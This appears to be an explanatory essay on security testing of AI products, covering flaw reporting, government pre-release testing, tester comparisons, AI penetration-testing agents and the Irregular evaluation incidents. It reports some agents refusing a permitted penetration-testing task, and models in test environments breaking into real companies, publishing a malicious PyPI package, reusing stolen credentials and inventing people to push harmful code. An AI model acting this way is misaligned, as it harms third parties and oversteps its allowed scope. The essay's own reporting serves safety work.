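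None of the accounts estimates how many flaws the testers missed. This is very hard to know for real systems, because a flaw that everyone has missed leaves no record until somebody finds it. The three partial vulnerabilities FAR.AI found might have been most of the flaws in the area it tested or a small fraction of them. Without knowing that fraction, a reader can't tell from the testers' successes whether outside testing is enough.

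### Reporting a flaw without an invitation

The institutes and contestants had permission to attack, but many independent testers don't, and they risk being banned. OpenAI's usage policies forbid users to bypass its protective measures. The company bans people who seek help with biological weapons and may report extreme cases to the police. Its enforcement system can hardly distinguish a researcher who probes those safeguards without an agreement from someone who wants a weapon. AISI could work freely because OpenAI had turned off the bans for it.

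*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers fear they will lose their accounts or face legal action if they test a model or publish what they find. The paper asks AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosure. This promise, called a safe harbour, would remove much of the danger, but it would not stop a prosecutor, or a customer whose private data the researcher has exposed, from taking legal action.

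A second paper by some of the same researchers, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), argues that the reporting of AI flaws lags far behind practice in software security. It proposes standard reports, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and come with legal protection, and a way to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. Sharing reports is important because a jailbreak discovered on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models.

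Testers can have trouble finding the right place to report a flaw. For the FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels for reports. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of flaw, and some people give up and post their jailbreaks on social media. Only three of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous.

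The forms ask for very different things. MITRE's has 53 fields, and OpenAI's form for security vulnerabilities has seven. A short form encourages people to report but may not give the developer enough information to reproduce the flaw. Claude, for example, is available in several versions and modes, on Anthropic's website and inside other companies' products, and the same input may produce different results in each. Most forms record only the model's name, or leave other details to an open text box.

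If a model produces sexual images of a child, a researcher who saves one as evidence and attaches it to a report may be committing a crime, whatever the motive. Only one of the 12 systems had guidance on such material.

FLARE-AI is a proposed system meant to solve the practical problems of reporting flaws. The reporter first answers a few questions about the kind of flaw, and the form then shows only the further questions that apply. Six fields are compulsory. The system produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter can download it or send it to several developers and public registries at once. Red-teamers tried prototypes by filing reports on real flaws they had found earlier, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the system.

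A better reporting form should save an independent tester hours of work, and may help a developer learn about a flaw first found in a competitor's model. But it cannot make the recipients fix the flaw, and anonymity gives the reporter limited protection when the developer can search its logs for the account that carried out the attack.

### Who decides whether outsiders may test

The institutes' access also depends on AI companies' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

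In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations without first letting Britain's AISI test it, the Financial Times reported. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only days earlier.

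Anthropic gave no public reason. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that AISI had reported troubling behaviour by Anthropic's previous model, Mythos 5, a few weeks earlier. In cyber tests with internet access and without the usual safeguards, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm.

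There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld the next model because of that report, but the episode shows why a developer might have mixed motives for withholding one. An outside test can embarrass the company, and it can also endanger people outside the test if the testers remove the safeguards and the containment fails. Anthropic had already paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is being cautious or is just reluctant to be tested. Either way, AISI loses the chance to test the model before release, when the developer can still change the safeguards before customers depend on them.

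Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official justified the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies", as quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

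AISI was soon testing unreleased American models again. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI confirmed that the institute had worked with a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The published results, in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), cover whether the models could break into a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled. This is important for a government to know, but it only tests what a model can do to other people's systems. A customer who wants to know whether a stranger's email can hijack a product built on the model would need a different test and permission to run it.

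## In-house reviewers, outside testers and automated tools compared on the same target

To measure how many flaws a tester misses, researchers need a system whose flaws they already know, or several testers working on the same system. The comparisons that meet this condition come from ordinary software, such as web applications, browsers and a university network. Their percentages don't apply directly to AI products, but the comparisons show how much testers differ and how often they duplicate each other's work.

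### How much one reviewer misses

In 2013 a team that included David Wagner published an experiment in which 30 hired developers each read the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These were of three common types, including SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. None of the developers found all seven.

More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings may partly reflect a reviewer's willingness to report anything suspicious. Boenisch and colleagues found that experienced model builders knew somewhat more about security, but someone who knows that an attack exists may still miss the line of code that permits it.

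If one reviewer misses many flaws, a company can add more reviewers. Suppose, as an invented example, that each reviewer has a 0.3 chance of finding a particular flaw and that the reviewers work independently. One reviewer misses the flaw with probability 0.7. Five reviewers all miss it with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 0.83.

Now suppose that reviewers with the same training all miss the same fifth of the flaws, and that the 0.3 chance applies to each of the rest. Five such reviewers find about two-thirds of all the flaws (0.8 × 0.83), ten find about 78%, and adding more never raises the total above 80%. A sixth reviewer with the same training adds about 4 percentage points, while one with different training, who has a 0.3 chance of finding each flaw, adds about 10.

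The builders who believed that attackers must first break into a company's back end had a blind spot of this kind. Five of them could review the email assistant and all miss the danger of a stranger's message. One colleague with security training might see it at once, and so might an outsider. The calculation favours reviewers with different training, who can be employees or outsiders.

Real flaws also vary in how hard they are to find. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten security professionals attack a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional had a student-level account and up to ten hours of active work over four days.

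Together, the ten testers found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, but no individual found more than 13. Most of them found the same two flaws. Most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people, so an eleventh tester would probably have added to the list. The findings overlapped so little partly because nobody could examine the network's 8,000 machines in ten hours, and testers of a small product would probably overlap more. Even so, a company that hires one good tester for a short visit should expect that person to miss much of what a second would find.

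### Four methods on a medical-records system

Switching methods can reveal as much as switching reviewers. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) applied four methods to OpenMRS, an open-source medical-records system with nearly four million lines of code. The study repeated, on a much larger system, a comparison Austin and Williams published in 2011.

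Two of the methods were manual. In planned testing, people wrote test cases from a published security standard and ran them. In exploratory testing, they looked for weaknesses without a script, much as an attacker might. The other two used commercial and open-source tools. Dynamic scanners send automatically generated inputs to a running program without seeing its code, and static scanners search the code for suspicious patterns.

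| Method | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws no other method found | Average flaws found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Dynamic scanners | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static scanners | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The four methods found 1,033 distinct flaws, only 30 of which were found by more than one method. Static scanners produced by far the longest list, but most of the flaws on it were minor. Exploratory testing found the most severe flaws, including 119 of the 150 severe injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as a command. Planned testing found few flaws but covered the widest range of categories, presumably because testers following the standard checked things they would not have thought of themselves.

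Exploratory testing had the advantage of many more testers, 62 students from a graduate security course. They filed 484 reports, which the researchers reduced to 185 flaws after removing duplicates and mistakes. The students also averaged more flaws per hour than the other methods, but that average counts a flaw once for each student who found it. A company that paid all 62 students would have got fewer distinct flaws per paid hour than that average.

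The rate of 2.22 flaws an hour may not be typical. In the earlier comparison, six people spent a combined 30 hours on exploratory testing of one smaller medical-records system and found eight flaws, while one person spent 15 hours on another system and found none. The difference could come from the systems, the people or how the researchers counted flaws.

Static scanners improved a great deal between the two studies. In the earlier one, between 74% and 98% of their alerts were false, depending on the system, compared with about 2% in 2022. The researchers used different tools on a different system in 2022, so some of the drop may not be due to better scanners, but companies should be wary of dismissing scanners because of their old reputation.

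Students and researchers did all the work on OpenMRS, so the comparison is between methods. It cannot show whether OpenMRS's own developers or an experienced firm would have found more with the same methods.

### Insiders, outsiders and the price of a bounty

Browsers allow a more direct comparison, because their developers employ security teams and also pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) examines Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Internal teams and outside bounty hunters found significantly different types of vulnerability, which is a good reason to use both. The mix of types that attackers exploited was different from either group's. The paper therefore recommends that browser developers pay hunters more for the types attackers are likely to exploit, and encourage them to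 examine versions still in development.

*Hackers vs. Testers* (Votipka et al., 2018) offers one explanation for the difference between insiders and outsiders, based on interviews with 25 people who either tested software before release or hunted for vulnerabilities afterwards. The two groups described similar steps but got different results, largely because their experience had taught them different things about security. If that is right, working in-house does not in itself limit what a tester can find. A company could give its testers some of the hunters' experience, for instance by having them attack other products.

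Bounties look cheap beside salaries. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) puts the cost of Google's Chrome programme at about $580,000 over three years and that of Mozilla's Firefox programme at about $570,000. Google paid 501 bounties, averaging about $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid 190, averaging about $3,000. Mozilla's average had changed little by 2017 to 2019, when it paid $965,750 for 348 bugs, or $2,775 each.

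Each programme in the 2013 study cost about $190,000 a year. Lin and colleagues use an average salary of about $125,000 for an American penetration tester in 2025, before an employer's other costs. Google was therefore getting about 167 flaws a year for roughly the price of one or two specialists. Finifter and colleagues conclude that both programmes compare favourably with hiring full-time researchers. SecurityWeek reported the advantage as anywhere from two to hundreds of times, which is too wide a range for setting a budget.

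Part of this saving comes from unpaid work, because Google pays outside hunters only when they find something but pays salaried researchers either way. Most people who received a reward had received only one, and these programmes did not typically provide a full-time income. Chrome and Firefox could attract such people because they are famous and have millions of users. A company with a little-known email assistant might attract hardly anyone with the same rewards.

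Bounties did not replace other kinds of testing either. They supplied 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories over the period and 24% of those in Firefox's. A salaried researcher can also do work that earns no bounty, such as advising on a design before anyone writes the code.

The same study may show the value of that advice. Firefox had far more critical vulnerabilities than Chrome, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to a difference in architecture. Mozilla later rebuilt Firefox to run as several sandboxed processes.

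### Estimating the flaws nobody found

A company that has both in-house reviewers and outside testers examine the same target can compare the flaws each group found to estimate how many remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that insiders find 12 flaws in the email assistant, outsiders find 10, and 4 flaws are on both lists. The insiders found 4 of the outsiders' 10 flaws, or 40%. If the outsiders' list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the insiders found about 40% of the total. Since they found 12, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Together the two groups found 18 different flaws (12 + 10 − 4), so about 12 remain undiscovered.

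That estimate is too low if both groups favour the same easy flaws, because the extra overlap makes their searches look more thorough than they were. Suppose the assistant has 50 flaws, 10 easy and 40 hard. Each group finds 6 of the easy ones, and the insiders also find 6 hard ones and the outsiders 4, for totals of 12 and 10 as before. By chance, the lists would share about 4 flaws, nearly all of them easy. The formula again gives a total of about 30, which implies that 12 flaws remain unfound, but the true number is 32.

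The formula can also overestimate. On OpenMRS, static scanners found 823 flaws and students doing exploratory testing found 185, with only one flaw in common. From those figures, the formula estimates an absurd total of more than 152,000 flaws. The scanners and the students were looking for such different things that the small overlap is almost no help in estimating how many flaws they missed.

The estimate is most useful when two groups look for similar kinds of flaw and neither has seen the other's list. Giving outside testers a record of known vulnerabilities, as Anthropic did, would make the calculation meaningless. A company that wants an estimate could withhold the list from the outsiders for the first week. Even then, if both groups are drawn to easy flaws, the company should treat the result as a minimum.

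### Applying these results to AI products

Much of an AI product is ordinary software, and the comparisons apply fairly directly to that part. A static scanner might find the key to the mail server in the email assistant's code, or flag code that passes a model's output straight into a command. But a scanner that matches known patterns in source code has nothing to match in a model's weights, so it cannot determine whether the model will follow instructions in a malicious email.

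Counting distinct flaws is also harder. The dynamic scanners that Elder and colleagues used on OpenMRS produced about 34 correct alerts for every distinct flaw, and the researchers needed written rules to decide which alerts referred to the same one. An attacker can reword a single prompt injection in thousands of ways. If insiders and outsiders list each wording separately, their lists will hardly overlap, even when every entry exploits the same weakness.

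Counting routes and consequences would be more sensible. For example, the company could record "an outside email can cause a reply to a new address" as one flaw, whatever words the attacker used. This would make the lists comparable and show which permission needs changing. It would also hide some useful detail, since a filter may stop one family of wordings and not another.

Chance also affects these comparisons. In the OpenMRS study, the researchers could discard a report they could not reproduce. But an injection that works once in ten tries is hard to reproduce and may still be worth an attacker's time, as CAISI's repeated hijacking attempts on Claude showed. A tester who tries it only once will usually miss it. Two equally skilled testers may therefore disagree about an AI product by chance, so they need to record how many times they tried each attack.

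### AI agents against ten professionals

AI systems might supply some of the expertise that builders lack. Lin and colleagues gave several AI agents the same task on the university network as the ten professionals. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, uses one or more language models as a supervisor that divides the work and assigns targets to sub-agents. Another component checks each finding before the agent submits it. The researchers counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work, to match the professionals' time.

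| Tester | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one professional and ahead of nine. The score rewards severe and technically difficult findings, and the people who designed ARTEMIS also designed the score. That is a reason for caution, but ARTEMIS would still have come third by number of valid reports.

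The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, which came seventh, cost the often-quoted $18 an hour. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only model fees. A researcher watched every agent session, ready to stop it, and a member of the university's IT department monitored the network. A company that ran an agent on its own systems would need to pay someone to do much the same.

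However, the professionals in the experiment received $2,000 each. Their total pay works out to about $290 for each of their 69 valid reports. ARTEMIS cost roughly $65 per valid report for the better version and $30 for the cheaper one, excluding supervision. An agent could therefore still be cheaper if one person can supervise several at once.

The people and the agents missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run their own commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS struggled to use the page's graphical interface, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. It did better with an old server whose page would not load in modern browsers because its encryption was outdated. The professionals gave up when their browsers failed, but both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and exploited a flaw that no human had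 found there.

ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once by running up to eight sub-agents in parallel, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. But copies of one model are more like reviewers with the same training than independent experts. They can search a network faster but can still share a blind spot, so a company should be less reassured by eight sub-agents than by eight people with different backgrounds.

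Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities that the professionals had found and it had missed. With the hints, it found each one at least once. It seems to have been able to carry out these attacks already, and mainly needed direction on what to look for. This is encouraging for model builders, who know their product well but know few ways to attack it. The email assistant's builders could tell an agent which functions send mail and which data is private, and let it work out the attacks.

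Builders would still need someone who could choose and set up the agent. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, so the software around the model made a large difference. Two other agents refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models without refusals. Another stalled and found nothing. A builder with no security training might take an empty report from a weak agent as a sign that the system is secure.

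The experiment was shorter than the usual penetration test, which lasts one or two weeks, and the professionals might have used the extra time to pursue difficult leads. The IT staff knew about the test and allowed suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. The experiment included only ten people and one network, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat. Much stronger models have appeared since those tested, which date from 2025, so the results probably understate what agents can find now.

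ARTEMIS attacked a conventional network, but other agents have attacked AI products. OpenAI's automated attacker and Google DeepMind's groups of agents found prompt injections that worked on their own companies' models. Specialists built and ran both systems, so the results are better evidence that AI can extend an expert team's work than that it can replace the team.

### Who checks and repairs the findings

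Cheaper searching produces more reports, and somebody has to decide which of them are real. Only 2 of the professionals' 71 reports on the university network were invalid, compared with 2 of 11 from the better version of ARTEMIS and 5 of 11 from the cheaper one, even though ARTEMIS checked its findings before submitting them. It once reported logging in with a default password because the server had replied "200 OK". The server had rejected the password and sent back the login page, which a person looking at a browser would have seen immediately.

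Older tools can be far worse. One of the dynamic scanners produced 2,862 alerts about OpenMRS, of which 2,597 were false, and found only about a dozen distinct flaws. If each false alert took five minutes to dismiss (a figure made up for illustration), dismissing them all would take more than 200 hours. Of the false alerts, 2,484 concerned a single type of attack, in which someone reaches files outside the folder they are allowed to see. Someone who understood both the scanner and OpenMRS could have adjusted the rules for that attack and avoided most of the work.

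Judging severity also took knowledge of the product. The static scanners rated as high severity 233 places where the code did not sufficiently restrict incoming requests. A dynamic scanner had rated a similar flaw as low, and Elder and colleagues classed all 233 as less severe. The OpenMRS team pointed out that error messages revealing its source code were a minor problem, because anyone can already download the code. The same messages might matter a great deal to a company that keeps its code secret. An outside tester cannot judge the severity of such a flaw without asking the people responsible for the product.

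For ordinary software, the shortage seems to be shifting from people who can find flaws to people who can judge and repair them. The change is far from complete, since the best professional still beat every agent on the university network, and hard flaws may remain hard to find. AI may also take over some of the judging and repair. Lin and colleagues write that ARTEMIS can propose usable patches, but they do not report testing how many worked.

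The university's IT staff helped to check the findings, and the university repaired every vulnerability before the researchers published. OpenMRS needed more people to make its repairs, and a group of students at North Carolina State University helped. The students realised that three flaws reported on three different pages all came from one error in a shared search function. The testers had reported them separately because they were looking at the pages and not at the code behind them, which needed only one fix.

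## What goes wrong when security work is handed to an outside firm

A company that hires outside testers depends on their equipment as well as their skill. In 2026, a fault in one firm's test environments led AI models to break into real companies. The firm's clients included four large AI developers.

The firm was Irregular, an Israeli start-up that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers want to know this before they release a model so they can add suitable safeguards. Irregular builds simulated company networks and sets the model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve secret information. The usual protections against misuse are turned off to show what the model itself can do, so the test is safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers.

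Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one of these exercises, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the addresses of its target inside the simulation. Irregular's engineers had invented the name, but it matched a real internet domain that their background check had missed. The environment also had a live internet connection. The model stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it attacked the real domain.

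### What the models did

Anthropic told its Claude models in their prompts that they had no internet access. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and attacked the real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the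 model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Its first search had missed transcripts from a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cyber evaluations, and found nothing else as serious.

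OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during an exercise run by Irregular. The details of Meta's case come second-hand from EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Google confirmed its case to the Guardian. The Irish Times also ran the Guardian's article, as *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

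| Client | When it happened | What the model did | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Broke into several organisations in four incidents | 30 July; the January incident in September |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Exploited a basic flaw in a site that shared the fictional target's name, and used credentials it found | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | Exploited a flaw, read information and changed a website's database | Early August |
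| Google | May | Guessed one company's password and used publicly posted credentials to enter two others | September |

Google said its model stopped in each case once it recognised that the company was real. Google told the three companies, but decided it did not need to tell the public because the model had done no damage.

Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It changed its view after researchers re-ran the models from points in the original transcripts. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5 disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Irregular's set-up therefore only partly explains the incidents. Anthropic still believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

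### The checks that nobody made

Anthropic states that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic looked for it. The two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from its in-house test environment and broken into another company's systems. Bringing the work in-house would therefore not have removed the danger.

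Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Someone could have tested every route to the internet before the evaluations began, or monitored the logs while they ran. Both companies could have read the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. The prompt was also flawed because it didn't limit where Claude could look for the secret information.

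Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves at least thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after the model had taken hundreds of turns. They are hard for monitoring software to pick out because legitimate exercises also consist of attacks. Anthropic originally counted about one incident per 23,500 runs, which is consistent with Irregular's rate, although the two companies may not have counted the same kinds of run.

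Irregular's figures reasonably excuse missing the incidents in the logs. If 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, someone who reads 100 transcripts chosen at random has about a 1% chance of seeing an example, and would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. But the connection should still have been tested. An engineer can try to open an outside web page from inside the environment before the exercise starts, and the result does not depend on how rarely models misbehave.

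The engineer would also need to know what the result should be. Irregular allows controlled internet access in some evaluations, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which a written description of the network might have prevented. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's setup and agree on it with the client.

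In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had plenty of people who could have tested the connection, but it relied on the contractor's environment to be sealed.

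The company behind the email assistant could make a similar mistake. Suppose it hires a firm to try prompt injections on a copy of the assistant that is still connected to the live mail server. A successful test could then send a customer's invoices to a stranger. The builders can prevent this without knowing how to devise the attacks, but they need to ask which server the copy uses and check the answer by sending a message from it.

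Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere.
- The prompt states what is in scope, and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
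- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

The UK's AI Security Institute made similar changes after its own incident with Mythos 5, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### One issue or several

Irregular says the disclosures all refer to one issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario". In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026), a spokesperson calls it "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

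The two companies cannot both be right unless they mean different things by "scenario". The clash of names explains why Opus 4.7 attacked that particular company, but not why Mythos 5 published a package on PyPI or why the research model scanned thousands of unrelated targets. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents are not a single incident just because they share a cause.

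The most likely explanation is that one kind of mistake in the network settings affected several exercises. This fits what Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November. According to EconoTimes's summary, he said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and cited time pressure. He also said Irregular corrected the problem the same day, presumably the day the firm learned of it, because the incidents were spread over about six months.

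The disagreement affects what Irregular has to fix. A better check on fictional names would protect the owner of a real domain with the same name, but even then a model with an open connection could reach almost anyone. Irregular proposes to recheck names before each run and to strengthen its containment, but its post examines only the shared-name incident in detail.

Irregular did not publish the total number of incidents either. In August it wrote that it had waited to publish its account until after public comments from "all relevant customers". It had already told Google about the Gemini break-ins by then, but Google did not confirm them until September, after the Wall Street Journal had found out. Either Irregular did not consider Google a relevant customer or its statement was wrong. A contractor may not be free to name a client, but anyone who trusted the statement in August would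 have concluded that only three developers were affected.

Some of the criticism of Irregular was too harsh. The Record reported that the firm's post did not say whether the victims had been informed, but the post now says they were. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that in September an Irregular spokesperson confirmed that Google's case had the same cause and said the firm had resolved all known issues weeks earlier.

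An independent investigation could settle the remaining questions. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's employees for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November. It did release a report on Anthropic's AI research that month, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was a separate project. Irregular's promised white paper on safer evaluations had no publication date as of 3 November. Until one of these appears, almost everything the public knows about the case comes from the companies involved.

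### Four clients of one supplier

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the main problem behind the break-ins lay with one supplier, and that people had misread them as four developers losing control of four models. The argument is persuasive about the open connection. Constantin dates the incidents to May, but the companies' own dates run from January to early July. None of the four clients seems to have noticed for half a year.

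If four clients each assume that their shared supplier has sealed the environment, they do not provide four independent chances to catch the error. They are like code reviewers who all had the same training and share a blind spot.

Sharing a supplier also had an advantage, because once somebody had found the problem, the supplier could warn its other clients. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later and Google by the end of the month. With four separate suppliers, one error would probably have affected fewer clients, but a client with a similar fault might have had no warning.

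A commentary in SC Media proposes three contract terms for companies that buy AI testing. First, the supplier should keep a dated record of every run, showing the version of the environment, its actual network access, the permitted targets and the safeguards in force. Second, the supplier should notify a client of any serious defect in an environment the client's tests used, even if the defect was found during someone else's test. Third, the client should have the right to ask which of its past runs the defect affected.

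These are one columnist's suggestions, and the column gives no example of a contract that includes them. They look most useful for small companies. Anthropic could search millions of transcripts itself, but the maker of an email assistant would probably depend on the supplier to tell it whether its tests were affected. The record also has to exist before anything goes wrong, because logs expire and people may forget which settings a test used.

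The Irregular case shows that a client can need some security knowledge of its own just to supervise the firm it hires. It is not evidence of how many flaws an outside firm finds or misses in a product, because Irregular was measuring what models can do to other systems, not auditing its clients' defences.

### Limited time and a narrow scope

Firms that examine a client's product also work to a deadline, within a scope that the client usually sets. Reviewers can still be honest about the limits of a short review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review at the outset as relatively lightweight. A reader who sees only that METR reviewed the report could easily assume that the review was much more thorough.

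Several AI developers have since promised some outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic gave it to a team of six from METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs responded, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread. This is only a vendor's opinion, but employee-level access is indeed useful only to people who have time to use it. Six people with the same access to the email assistant's far smaller codebase might be able to examine most of it.

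Testers can also make better use of limited time if the client gives them specific claims to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo evaluates AI systems itself, so it would benefit if developers adopted this proposal. The proposal concerns models that might secretly work against their developers, but the method would suit ordinary security too. A claim such as "No email from a stranger can make the assistant write to a new address" is more useful to a tester than "The assistant is secure", because one successful attack would disprove it and the tester can see which permissions to examine. Apollo warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

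Outside firms can also save time by checking the client's tests without repeating them. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them to be dangerous. Repeating its experiments would have taken a lot of computing power, so it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks and recommend improvements. This is a sensible division of work when tests need so much computing power, but it is a weaker check than a fresh attack, because the assessors see only the results of attacks that the company thought to try or that they persuade it to add.

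### Who pays the testers

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have much less power than the AI companies they assess, face potential conflicts of interest and have no uniform rules to follow. A contracted firm has a reason to please its client because it wants to be hired again.

An outside firm's conflict of interest is likely to be worse in an audit meant for customers than in a private penetration test. A company that orders a private test usually wants to hear about flaws and may feel cheated by a report that finds none, whereas one that orders an audit to show to customers wants a favourable judgement and could look for a more lenient auditor next year. Audits are also the reports that outsiders are asked to rely on.

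METR avoids part of the problem by relying on donations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both. Donations are also unlikely to pay for testing thousands of ordinary AI products.

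A contract can reduce the conflict but not remove it. The client can agree to pay the full fee whatever the testers find, and to settle what they may publish before testing starts. A large customer of the email assistant could go further and choose the testers itself. The testers would then want to please the customer, who has more reason than the client does to want to learn about flaws before handing over its mailboxes.

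### Reports that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or remove any part of it. They report that Anthropic removed nothing, and that they made minor changes in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions. Such a right can influence a report even when the client never uses it, because the writers know about it.

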